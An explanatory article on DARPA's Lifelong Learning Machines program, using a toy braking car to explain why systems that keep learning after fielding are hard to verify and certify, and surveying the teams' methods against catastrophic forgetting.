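# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines Program and the Assurance of Systems That Keep Learning

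## Fixed systems, learning systems and what assurance means

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that learn a sequence of tasks over their working life while keeping the skills they already have. Developers train and test most machine-learning systems before putting them into use, a step called fielding or deployment, and the systems learn nothing afterwards. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year program, now complete, to build systems that keep learning after fielding. Building such a system does not settle whether anyone can certify it the way regulators certify an aircraft, because certification tests examine the system as it was on the day of the test.

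### A car that learns to drive on snow

Hava Siegelmann, the computer scientist who ran L2M in its first years, used winter driving to explain the program. One example in her *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) is a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them, and she discussed snow and ice again in an interview with Federal News Network as she returned to her university.

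A much simpler car is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose that its only job is to stop at a line, and that it decides when to brake by one rule:

d = θ × v²

Here v is the car's speed in meters per second, d is the distance before the line at which it starts to brake, and θ (theta) is the car's only parameter, a number inside the model that is set by training and not by an engineer. A real driving system has a great many parameters, but they play the same role.

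Training is the process that finds a value for θ. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the most common kind, supervised learning, in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The algorithm runs the model on labeled examples, uses a cost function to measure the gap between the model's output and the expected one, and adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters based on rewards or penalties for its actions. For the toy car, the examples are recorded stops, each labeled with the right braking distance. If every recording comes from dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of about 0.7, training produces a θ of about 0.073. From 50 kilometers per hour, the car then starts to brake 14 meters before the line and stops on it.

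On snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the same stop takes 49 meters, and θ should be about 0.255. The car still starts to brake 14 meters from the line because its θ is fixed at 0.073, and it crosses the line at about 42 kilometers per hour.

In this field, a task is a job together with the conditions in which the system does it, so stopping on dry asphalt and stopping on snow can count as two tasks. The input distribution is the mix of situations that reach the system's sensors, including how often each one occurs. Snow is almost absent from the mix for a car in Phoenix but makes up much of it for a car in Duluth in January. Distribution shift is a change between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. If the Phoenix car is moved to Duluth, its inputs shift even though no part of the car has broken.

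Siegelmann told Federal News Network that AI does very well at computer games while the screen stays exactly the same, but that a small change in the picture or its brightness may make it fail. Changes can also occur within the system itself, and Siegelmann listed internal changes alongside external ones in 2018. Worn tires, for instance, lengthen a car's stopping distance even when the road looks the same to its camera. Regulators try to prepare systems for changing conditions through the training data. EASA expects a developer to train on data that are complete and representative of the environment in which the system will work. This helps with known conditions such as snow, but much less with conditions that nobody thought to record.

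### Four arrangements that share one vocabulary

People use "learning", "adaptive" and "updating" loosely to describe four different arrangements. The table distinguishes them, using the toy car as an example.

| Kind of system | What changes after fielding | The car in its second winter | Learning after fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing | θ is still 0.073 | No |
| Reissued model | The maker retrains the model and ships a new version | A new version arrives with one θ for dry roads and another for snow | No |
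| Self-updating model | The system changes its own parameters in use | θ has moved a little after every bad stop | Yes |
| Fixed parameters, changing memory | The parameters stay put; stored records change | The car has a record of the grip it measured, and an unchanged rule reads that record | Yes, if the record lasts and steers later behavior |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a system "learned AI" if it stays static in operation and "learning AI" if it keeps changing. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operating environment. The FAA acknowledges that practitioners have no agreed terms, and it avoided the common pair "offline" and "online" because readers might think of the internet.

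By this standard the reissued model is learned AI, however often the maker reissues it. Its training data may well come from cars already on the road, but the maker does the training, and the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version. The drawback is delay. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), Siegelmann complained that developers have to take a system out of service and retrain it to handle a new kind of situation, which she said does not scale. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) called the process long and arduous. DARPA was justifying a program in both cases and left out an advantage of the method, which is that a maker can retrain once and send the result to every car. The FAA partly agrees with the complaint, since the need to assure each update limits how often a maker can ship one.

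L2M set out to build the self-updating model. DARPA illustrated its 2017 announcement with a driverless car that uses its sensor data to steer and also "to modify its own programming and database". The updating could also happen while the car is parked. Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a talk about work at HRL Laboratories for the program, paired an "attentive car when driving" with a "dreaming car when parked". A car that retrained itself overnight would still be learning after fielding, because nobody would test the updated version before the car was next driven.

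People misclassify the fourth arrangement most often. The toy car could instead use the rule d = v² / (2 × g × m), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared) and m is the grip that the car measured at its last stop. The rule never changes, but when m falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the braking point moves from 14 meters to 49, exactly as it would if the car had rewritten θ, and a passenger could not tell the two designs apart. If a locked model is one whose parameters do not change after approval, this car is locked, even though it brakes differently in February than it did in September.

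On the second view it counts as learning after fielding, and there is some official support for that view. In describing a separate program, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA observed that existing safety standards do not extend to advanced levels of autonomy, where behavior depends on the system's memory of the stimuli it has received. It defined a learning-enabled component by the "background knowledge" that the component acquires and updates in operation, a definition that covers a database as well as a set of parameters. The boundary is a matter of degree, though. A memory that empties when the driver switches off the engine is close to an ordinary sensor reading. So is a memory that holds a single number, because a tester can try every plausible value of m before the car goes on sale. The same method would work for a single θ, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters or a database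 that grows with every trip. At that size the two designs pose much the same problem to whoever must approve them.

### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave as required. For safety, the FAA defines it as all the activities and artifacts that provide sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of checking, which NASA's guidance for engineers distinguishes by the question each is meant to answer.

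Verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" Engineers compare the product with its written requirements by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The toy car passes verification because it meets its specification, which calls for a stop within 15 meters from 50 kilometers per hour on dry asphalt. Validation answers the question "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers try the product under realistic conditions, with typical users, to find out whether it meets the customer's needs where it will be used. For a buyer in Duluth, the car fails validation even though it meets its specification. Its maker can't rely on a good record in Phoenix either. NASA warns engineers who reuse a product not to rely on evidence from its original application, and to verify and validate it again for the new one.

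Certification, the last step, is an authority's formal acceptance that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. NASA describes it as an audit in which the authority receives the evidence from verification and the other activities.

NASA verifies a design once, however many flight units it later builds, "as long as the design doesn't change". Each unit then gets only a smaller set of acceptance tests to show that its workmanship matches the verified design. This makes the process affordable, but it depends on the units being alike. Self-updating cars would not stay alike for long. After one winter, a car in Duluth and a car in Phoenix would have different values of θ, and for a verifier's purposes they would be two designs. A fleet of ten thousand cars could contain ten thousand designs, none of them quite the one that engineers verified.

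A fixed model at least stays the same after it is assessed, but it is still hard to assure. Conventional methods trace each low-level requirement up to a higher one, so that a reviewer can see why every piece of the design is there. The FAA points out that training breaks those links, because the weights of a neural network perform simple arithmetic and nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement for the aircraft. The agency expects its existing performance-based regulations to work for learned AI, but it finds the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate.

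### How an approval attaches to one version

A case from ordinary aviation software, with no machine learning in it, shows why that matters. In the fall of 2025 an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without any command from the crew. The autopilot stayed engaged, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to a possible malfunction in version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, a flight-control unit. On November 28 EASA ordered operators to move the affected airplane configurations from L104 to L103+ before their next flight, by replacing or modifying the units.

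EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that emergency order in July 2026, lists part number 3945129118 as an affected unit and 3945129117 as a serviceable one. The agency also accepts later units that Airbus has cleared for installation, unless they are L104. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 airplanes, of which about 550 might need the change, at an estimated three hours of labor each. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) put the number of aircraft worldwide at around 6,000. It reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update, while older aircraft needed new hardware.

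Every step of that response relied on all copies of a version being identical. One event on one airplane was enough for the FAA to conclude that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other airplanes of the same type design. Operators could identify the suspect units by their labels and go back to an earlier version with its own service record. Had the computers been adjusting themselves in flight, the label "L104" would have identified only the version they started from. Investigators would have had to determine whether the other airplanes still shared the fault and whether some had developed faults of their own. Operators could still have restored the factory copy, but the units would have lost everything they had learned since.

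### Two needs in tension

The argument for letting a system change starts with a fixed system repeating its mistakes. Siegelmann illustrated this on a slide with a machine that "keeps making the same mistakes over and over" once the situation has changed. The toy car runs the line at 42 kilometers per hour on both the first snowy morning and the fiftieth, and so does every other car with the same θ. Siegelmann told Federal News Network that the experience in such systems belongs to whoever prepared the data in advance, although people in the field often describe the systems themselves as improving with experience.

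She put the conclusion more strongly to Communications of the ACM, saying that nobody will ever be safe in a self-driving car without lifelong learning. The argument does not support that much. A fixed car can be safe on snow if its maker foresaw snow, or if the car can recognize conditions outside its training and slow down or refuse to drive. A reissued car can be safe from its second winter on. The argument shows only that somebody has to supply the missing experience, and that if the system cannot do it in use, the maker has to do it faster than the conditions change. That looks manageable for snow, which comes back every year, but much less so for a vehicle that meets something new far from its maker, which may be why the idea appealed to a defense agency in particular.

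But a system that has changed is no longer the one the testers examined. Suppose the toy car's θ has risen to 0.255 over a winter of learning. In April, on dry asphalt, it starts to brake 49 meters before the line, which the driver behind does not expect. The dry-road test results on file are still accurate, but they describe a car with a θ of 0.073. The learning can also go wrong in winter, if a faulty sensor reports good grip on ice and the car adjusts to match. The FAA lists such cases, in which a system learns anomalous, ungeneralizable or inaccurate information, and treats learning AI as a subject for continuing research. According to DARPA, current approaches to assurance assume that a system does not learn and evolve once it is deployed.

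Since nobody can qualify every version of a system that modifies itself, the FAA reasons that the assurance strategy has to address the learning. It lets developers base the safety case on either the operating environment or the learning process. It also suggests that regulators may need new rules for either one, such as active monitoring of performance or recurrent certification.

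## What the Lifelong Learning Machines program set out to build

The FAA's idea that assurance may have to cover the learning itself had a precedent in L2M. When DARPA announced the program on March 16, 2017, it asked for machines that would improve with experience "while remaining constrained within a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". Over the next five years, the teams put most of their effort into the learning rather than the limits.

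### From announcement to completion

DARPA planned a four-year program and invited prospective bidders to a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on March 30. The formal solicitation followed on April 12, according to *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (Mishory, 2017), and teams had until June 21 to respond. DARPA told bidders that AI was hard to use in military supply chains, logistics and visual recognition because many details of those jobs cannot be defined in advance. It ruled out research that promised only incremental improvements, according to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’*, and expected work to begin on November 1.

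At least some of the contracts took longer. SRI International, a research institute in California, won one on January 29, 2018, and its award notice listed $1,066,830 for Phase 1 and $1,097,750 for an optional Phase 2. The cost of the whole program can't be calculated from those sums, because by March 2019 DARPA was supporting 30 groups through grants and contracts of different sizes and lengths.

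The teams mostly built separate components in Phase 1, and a few larger groups combined components into complete systems in Phase 2. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, ran its last evaluation in month 21 of Phase 2, and its contract ended in May 2022, according to *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022). If the months were counted from the start of Phase 2, the phase must have begun by about August 2020.

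Siegelmann still ran the program in March 2019. By October 2021 Ted Senator had become program manager, and he opened DARPA's workshop *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), where the teams presented their systems to possible users. DARPA now lists L2M as complete but gives no end date. Teledyne Scientific, another main contractor, finished on March 31, 2022, two months before HRL, so the work seems to have wound down that spring.

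### Engineering and biology

DARPA divided L2M into two technical areas. In the engineering area, teams developed complete learning systems and their components, and bidders could propose to demonstrate software or a physical machine. In the biology area, researchers studied how living things learn so engineers could turn those mechanisms into algorithms. DARPA wanted ideas from simple animals and even organisms without brains, which behave in remarkable ways with little biological machinery.

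Siegelmann wanted a new computing paradigm as well as better algorithms. She argued that computers have, since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, run prewritten programs that cannot adapt as they execute. Her 2018 slides called the new paradigm "super-Turing". A Turing machine changes its output in response to its input, and a super-Turing machine would also change its program. Most of L2M's goals did not require a new paradigm. An ordinary computer can overwrite its own stored parameters, which is all the toy car does when it adjusts θ. Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues (2022) reported in *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* that Teledyne's learning algorithm ran on a commodity processor.

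### Five capabilities, later three

Siegelmann listed five core capabilities in 2018. The toy car from the previous section illustrates each of them.

- Continual learning means learning during operation from data that are not "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. Data are i.i.d. if every example comes at random from one unchanging mix. Roads don't work like that: the car meets snow for weeks on end and then not at all until the next winter.
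- Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances means applying old skills in new situations without losing them. A car that has learned to stop on snow should learn to stop on wet leaves after fewer bad stops, and it should still stop properly on dry asphalt.
- Goal-driven perception means choosing what to look at in light of the mission. The line and the road surface matter to the car, and a billboard doesn't.
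- Selective plasticity means balancing the retention of old skills against the acquisition of new ones, and knowing when to learn at all. One long skid on an oil patch is a poor reason to change θ for every road.
- Safety and monitoring means "ensuring correct behavior in a system that continues to change", in Siegelmann's words.

By Phase 2 the list was shorter, and safety no longer had its own heading. HRL Laboratories' *STELLAR Program Aims for Autonomous Vehicles With Permanent Memories* gave three conditions that the program set for lifelong learning. A system had to learn continually from a stream of new and recurring tasks, transfer what it learned from one task to another, and keep doing so over an arbitrarily long life with limited memory and time. DARPA's description of the 2021 workshop gave nearly the same conditions.

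DARPA had not dropped the safety aim, and its program page, *L2M*, still describes systems that "are subject to safety limits". But the teams had less reason to work on it. At the workshop Pilly, who led HRL's project, listed nine measures of lifelong learning, including "learn burn", a measure of adapting safely to new tasks. His table of results left out learn burn and had five measures, all of how well or how quickly the system learned.

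### Limits that the system cannot override

In 2017 DARPA asked for techniques to monitor a learning system's behavior, limit how far it can adapt, and intervene in its functions when necessary. For the toy car, monitoring could mean logging every change in θ and where each stop ended. Limiting adaptation could mean keeping θ within a permitted range, say from 0.07 to 0.26, which covers everything from dry asphalt to snow. Intervening could mean restoring θ's factory value or handing the brake to the driver.

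The range is easy to enforce. A few lines of code outside the learning algorithm can reject any θ beyond it, and the algorithm can't override them. Choosing a range that keeps the car safe is harder. A faulty sensor that reports good grip on ice could still bring θ back down to 0.073, which is within the limits, and the car would run the line as it did before it learned. A range wide enough for every road includes values that are wrong for any particular road, and narrowing it enough to exclude them leaves the car almost nothing to learn.

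HRL's team seems to have come closest to what DARPA asked for. It gave its driving system "reflexes" and "instincts" before deployment. The reflex module, which the French institute INRIA worked on, monitors the controller and takes over when required. The instinct network, from the IT University of Copenhagen, works alongside the part of the system that chooses actions and steers it away from hazards. The researchers tested the reflexes on the Atari games Space Invaders and River Raid, and the instincts in the simulated environment Safety Gym.

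These components depend on detecting danger, and one version of the reflex detector missed fatal events and raised false alarms. They may well make accidents rarer, but they aren't the kind of fixed limit DARPA described, because the system stays within bounds only when the detector or the trained network is correct.

Teledyne took a different approach to intervention, using an algorithm that measures its own uncertainty by comparing its input with what it has learned to expect. In experiments with the Atari game Pong, the system overrode its first choice of action when its uncertainty score was high. When Teledyne's simulated drone encountered an object unlike anything in its memory, the system could put the object in a new category and prompt a person to name it. This gives an operator some say over what the system learns, but only when the system registers uncertainty.

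### Five groups and their test worlds

Teledyne, HRL, SRI, Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Pennsylvania led the five groups that built complete systems in Phase 2. Most of the testing they reported was in simulation.

HRL's system had to drive an Audi TT or a Kawasaki Ninja motorcycle, which differ in mass, friction and steering, in a driving simulator called CARLA. The six task variants were the car in the correct lane at dusk, the motorcycle in the correct lane at night, and the motorcycle in the opposite lane at midday, each in clear weather and in heavy rain. By October 2021 the system had 11 components from HRL and its university partners. Pilly called combining them "a huge software integration problem", and he planned to remove components one at a time to find out what each contributed.

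Pilly's workshop slides also describe the practice HRL hoped to replace, in which the maker retrains and reissues a car's model. The maker has to test and verify all the core capabilities after retraining, so the update arrives several weeks after the unexpected event that prompted it. Pilly called this arrangement "unacceptable". He wanted cars that learn new conditions without forgetting old skills, with as little stored data and retraining as possible.

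Pilly's diagram includes the verification step, but his list of challenges doesn't include a replacement for it. A car that learns by itself saves the several weeks partly because nobody tests the result. At the end of the talk he returned to the problem, asking when a user would trust such a car enough to give it full autonomy. He suggested that the car could learn from the user's feedback and by imitation. That might earn the user's trust, but it would give a regulator little to examine.

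SRI's group used the strategy game StarCraft II as a stand-in for military command. Raghavan, who presented its work, made a strong case for learning on board. An adversary adapts and so decides which tasks the system will face, and a stealthy platform can't easily collect data and send them to a cloud server for retraining. He compared an F-16 airframe, with a known life of 8,000 hours, to a machine-learning model, whose useful life he gave as a row of question marks. The comparison also weakens his case, because engineers can state the airframe's life from knowing how it ages, and a model that updates itself in the field is harder to predict than one that goes out of date.

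Teledyne's group trained a simulated drone in AirSim, a flight simulator, to recognize vehicles and avoid obstacles. In an early demonstration, the drone could at first recognize sedans only from ground level, and it learned to recognize them from above as it climbed.

Argonne National Laboratory's group modeled its design on the insect brain, because a bee finds its way among places miles apart with about a million neurons and very little power. The group had harsh settings such as nuclear reactors in mind. It applied the design to radio signals and estimated that the processing component would need only 2,000 to 5,000 transistors. Argonne also pointed out that modulatory neurons, which regulate other neurons, can change what a network does without adjusting the strength of its connections, so a certifier who checked only the connection strengths would miss the change.

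The University of Pennsylvania had been part of L2M since Phase 1, when Siegelmann presented Eaton's Penn project on reusing and improving what a system has already learned.

A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) evaluated the groups every three months, starting in month 9. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues reported Teledyne's final scores as APL had documented them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines* describes tools that the laboratory built to test lifelong-learning systems, including L2Metrics, a library that calculates lifelong-learning scores from performance data. The laboratory also built L2Explorer, a 3D world that testers can reconfigure to create new tasks, and Meta Arcade, where they can vary the look, controls and rewards of simple games.

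### What the biology produced

DARPA described the program's first teams in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). The University of California, Irvine, studied how the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of memory. Tufts University studied regeneration in animals such as salamanders, with the aim of developing robots that alter their own structure. The University of Wyoming drew on how brains revise old memories, and aimed to build a system that uses context to select and reassemble the memories it needs.

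The Irvine idea had the most influence on the engineering. HRL Laboratories' *STELLAR System Will Enable Autonomous Systems to Learn for Life* (2018) explains that the hippocampus encodes the day's experience quickly and that the brain replays it during sleep, which consolidates new learning with old. HRL's version of this was its car that dreams while parked. Teledyne brought in researchers from Irvine and San Diego for a similar purpose, but their algorithms for handling memories offline were not ready in time for Teledyne's program evaluations.

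Some teams built physical machines. At the University of Southern California, Valero-Cuevas and his students made a robotic limb with animal-like tendons. Five minutes of random movement gave the algorithm enough data about the limb's structure to learn a walking task. The limb could also recover after something disturbed its balance. It learned one task quickly, but the work did not test whether it would keep a skill while learning others.

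Lipson's group at Columbia University worked on robots that learn a model of their own bodies from data on their movements, then use it to learn a task. The robot can keep the body model when the task changes, and keep what it knows about the task when its body changes. This would suit a car with worn tires, since only the car has changed.

In 2022, as the contracts were ending, Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, including Siegelmann, published the biology area's broadest statement, *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The article sets out the capabilities that lifelong learning requires and the biological mechanisms that might supply them, and describes the problem as "to a large extent unsolved".

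### Where the results went

Aguilar-Simon and colleagues described in detail what happened to Teledyne's algorithm afterward. They rated each use by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). They gave their highest rating, 7, to its transfer into Astrocyte, a Teledyne vision-software product.

A sorter for recyclable waste came close behind, at 6 to 7. A camera films a conveyor belt and a classifier identifies each item. The original classifier was about 90 percent accurate on a small set of classes but fell to 64 percent on 27 classes. Teledyne's replacement reached 88 percent, and users can add new classes on demand after fielding. Because a person decides when the sorter learns, it is much easier to supervise than a car that adjusts itself after every stop.

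Teledyne also used the algorithm in other DARPA programs. In Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a program about systems that can assess their own performance, the team trained the algorithm on the internal activity of a finished image classifier, which stayed unchanged. The algorithm then predicted from that activity alone whether the classifier would be right on new images, with about 80 percent accuracy, though the experiments ended early. A monitor like this could help assure a locked model, which may be more useful to a certifier than the ability to learn.

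Teledyne assigned all these ratings itself, and its list includes no fielded military system that keeps learning in service. In late 2021 the company was still testing on its SkyRaider drone, and SRI was looking for partners in surveillance and command.

DARPA continued to fund the subject through Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), which it opened in 2021 for "lifelong learning by agents that share their experiences with each other", according to the call quoted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ShELL program*. Teams could win up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and $700,000 for a year's work on a proof of concept, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021). They had to work out what knowledge agents should share, when and how to share it, and where the computing power would come from. L2M's teams were still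 working when ShELL opened, and the common subject is only weak evidence that ShELL used their methods. Sharing would make assurance harder, because one car's θ could change after another car made a bad stop.

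## Catastrophic forgetting and the methods used against it

After the toy car learned to stop on snow, it lost its earlier skill on dry asphalt, where it braked 49 meters before the line in April. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of this kind caused by training on something new. The car could not have avoided it, because it has one parameter, and dry asphalt and snow need different values. Neural networks have thousands or billions of parameters, usually enough for some setting to suit both the old task and the new one. They still forget because ordinary training does nothing to find that setting.

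### Forgetting worked out by hand

Two parameters are enough to show how this happens. Most parameters of a neural network are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Take a model with two of them:

prediction = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

In task A the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 0. Suppose the model has learned task A and its weights are (1, 0). It predicts 1 for both tasks, which is right for A and wrong for B.

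Training on B alone changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both of B's inputs are 1, so both weights fall by the same amount until they add up to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). B's prediction is right, but A's prediction, which depends only on w1, has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Weights of (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training stopped at (0.5, −0.5) because that was the solution to B nearest the starting weights, and there were no examples of A to correct the error.

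An obvious remedy is to penalize changes to the model's old weights. The result depends on which weights are penalized. In the table, the loss on B is half the squared error, and the penalty added to it is half the squared change in each penalized weight.

| Training on B | Final weights | Prediction for A (should be 1) | Prediction for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
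| Equal penalty on both weights | (2/3, −1/3) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Penalty on w1 only | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The equal penalty produces a compromise that fits neither task. The penalty on w1 alone works because task A multiplies w2 by zero, so w2 can change without affecting task A.

This cannot be determined from the weights alone. If the earlier task had been input (0, 1) with target 0, the weights (1, 0) would have solved it too. The only weights that solve both that task and B are (0, 0), so w2 would have to stay the same and w1 would have to change. Two models with identical weights can therefore need different updates to learn the same new task without forgetting. A method that reliably avoids forgetting has to store information about the past in addition to the current weights, or get it from outside. The L2M teams' methods differ mainly in what they store.

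### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the origin of one large family of methods. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at the AI laboratory DeepMind. When a task ends, the algorithm estimates how much each weight matters to it. Training on the next task then minimizes

loss on B + the sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (w − w*)²

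Here w* is the value of a weight at the end of task A, F is its importance, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. F comes from the Fisher information, which equals the curvature of the loss near a good solution. In the toy model, moving w1 raises A's error and moving w2 does not, so F is 1 for w1 and 0 for w2. EWC's solution is (1, −1).

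EWC needs no old data. It stores three numbers for each weight (its current value, its old value and its importance), and it has to know when the task changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made new tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. EWC learned both the first task and the second, while an equal penalty on all weights protected the first fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second, much as in the toy model.

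They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in rotation. Without protection, it never learned to play more than one at a time. With EWC it learned several, but its total score stayed below that of ten separate networks. To find out why, they added noise to the weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher estimate. This should have had no effect on the score, but it did as much harm as noise scaled to each weight's estimated uncertainty. The method had therefore underestimated how much some weights mattered.

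EWC also rates the importance of each weight separately, so it misses how weights work together. The toy model shows this if it learns the same two tasks in reverse order. Suppose it starts at (0, 0), which already solves B. Changing either weight alone worsens B's prediction, so F is 1 for both. Changing them by equal and opposite amounts would do no harm, but separate importances don't capture that. Training on A with λ at 1 then ends at (0.5, 0), which predicts 0.5 for both tasks, although (1, −1) solves both. Recording every pair of weights would fix the problem, but a network with a million weights would need a table with a trillion entries.

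On a different benchmark, EWC gave almost no protection. In *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*, Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, then tested whether the system could tell all ten apart without being told which pair an image came from. EWC scored 20.01 percent and a network with no protection scored 19.90 percent, about what a network would get if it knew only the last two digits. A likely reason is that "three" is never the right answer while a network trains on eights and nines, so the network steadily becomes less likely to give it. The pixel-shuffling tests avoid this problem because every task contains all ten digits.

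HRL's driving system used Sliced Cramér Preservation, a relative of EWC that Soheil Kolouri and three colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses the Cramér distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to find the weights that most affect the distribution of the network's outputs on earlier tasks, and it penalizes changes to them. If the penalty is too stiff, it can also keep the system from improving on those tasks. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023), written jointly by the Johns Hopkins evaluators and the L2M teams, describes one such case. When tasks came back several times in short blocks, HRL cut the stiffness of the penalty to a tenth and the system appeared to forget less, although the improvement was on the edge of statistical significance. HRL had predicted this, because the system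 only half learned a task in a short first block and a stiff penalty then made it harder to learn the rest.

### Replay and a sleep phase

Replay protects a model's behavior, rather than its weights as penalties do, by training on old examples together with new ones. If the toy model trains on A's example and B's at the same time, the only weights that give no error are (1, −1), and training reaches them whichever task came first, without anyone working out which weight matters. The simplest version of replay stores the examples themselves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the stored data, and the time needed to go through it, would grow with the number of tasks.

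SRI's group replaced most of the store with a model that generates examples. Its basic unit is the eigentask, a pair made up of a generator, which produces inputs that resemble those of past tasks, and a skill, which gives the right output for them. The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs to a few numbers and rebuild them. Given random numbers, it produces new inputs of the same kind. The system then works in a cycle:

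1. In the wake phase it stores examples of the current task in a temporary buffer.
2. When the buffer is full, the sleep phase starts by making a copy of the whole model.
3. The copy generates inputs and labels them with its own skills. The system discards any example for which the skill's confidence is 0.5 or less, and keeps the number of examples per label even.
4. The model trains on the generated examples mixed with the buffer, and the system empties the buffer.

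On the split digits, Raghavan and colleagues reached 90.7 percent this way, compared with 97.9 percent for a network trained on everything at once. On a harder benchmark that combined digits with pictures of clothing, the best version of their method scored 77.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for a competing method that kept a selection of real examples and 90.9 percent for training on everything at once.

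The gap shows the drawback of generated memories. The copy supplies the labels, so its mistakes become the next model's training data. If each sleep reduced the toy model's target for A by a tenth, five sleeps would lower its prediction for A from 1 to 0.59, even though the system had practiced A every time.

Replay reduced forgetting less in StarCraft II than it had on digits. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete agent that used a version of the sleep cycle to learn small combat and resource-gathering games. During each wake phase, an ordinary reinforcement learner practiced the current game, at first mostly following the sleep model's advice and later relying more on itself. The agent with replay took about two and a half times as long to run as a learner with no protection against forgetting, and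 it forgot only slightly less. The difference in forgetting was well within the spread between runs.

Sur and colleagues then compressed the stored observations from 96 bits per pixel to 8, so the same buffer could hold many more of them. Forgetting almost disappeared, but when the agent saw each of the six games once, its performance relative to single-task experts, where 1 means equal, fell from 1.17 to 0.77. At least part of the apparent reduction in forgetting may have come from the agent learning less in the first place.

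### Shared factors with task-specific parts

The University of Pennsylvania group kept something separate for every task. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, called their algorithm LPG-FTW. It builds the parameters for each task as

parameters for task t = L × s(t)

L is a shared library whose columns are reusable pieces of a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The short list of numbers s(t) sets how much of each piece task t uses.

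When a new task arrives, the algorithm holds the library L fixed and finds the best coefficients for that task. It then updates L, choosing the library that best fits the new task and an approximation of every old one. In the toy model, the library could be a single column, (1, 0). Task A would use it with a coefficient of 1 and task B with a coefficient of 0, so learning B would not disturb A.

The algorithm has to store the library, the coefficients for each task and running totals that summarize the old tasks. If tasks come back for more training, it must also keep a table of curvatures for each one. For a policy with a thousand parameters, each table holds a million numbers.

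Mendez and colleagues compared LPG-FTW with EWC on simulated walking robots whose gravity or body proportions changed from task to task. EWC often learned faster, since it starts each task with a policy that already works. But it forgot in five of the six sets of tasks, and in two of them it ended up worse than it had begun. LPG-FTW showed no forgetting in any set. It forgot a little on a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks and showed no measurable forgetting on a sequence of 48.

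Those results depend on giving the system a label that identifies the task it faces. A toy model that received the label for B while facing A would predict 0 because it couldn't use its knowledge of A, which would still be intact. A car would need someone or something to tell it whether it was on snow. The method also assumes that tasks come at random from a world that doesn't change. It worked less well in L2M's photorealistic household simulator, where it forgot until the team had searched for a better network design and tuned it. Baker and colleagues reported that the tuned system then learned less efficiently.

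### Deciding when to learn

A deployed system rarely receives a task label, so it has to determine whether a situation is new and whether to learn from it.

Teledyne's algorithm from the Pong experiments, Uncertainty-Modulated Learning (UML), decides how to learn from an input based on the mismatch between input and expectation. When the mismatch is small, the algorithm adjusts its long-term knowledge. When the mismatch is large, it reconfigures itself and examines the input again. When the mismatch is extreme, it learns the new item from a single example without overwriting existing knowledge that doesn't match it.

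UML needs a good description of its inputs, which Teledyne took from large pretrained image networks. It also recognizes tasks by their context, so the contexts must differ enough to tell apart. Black ice is a hard case because it looks like wet asphalt. If the camera's descriptions of the two were nearly the same, UML would detect only a small mismatch, and the car would revise its wet-road braking instead of learning black ice as a new surface.

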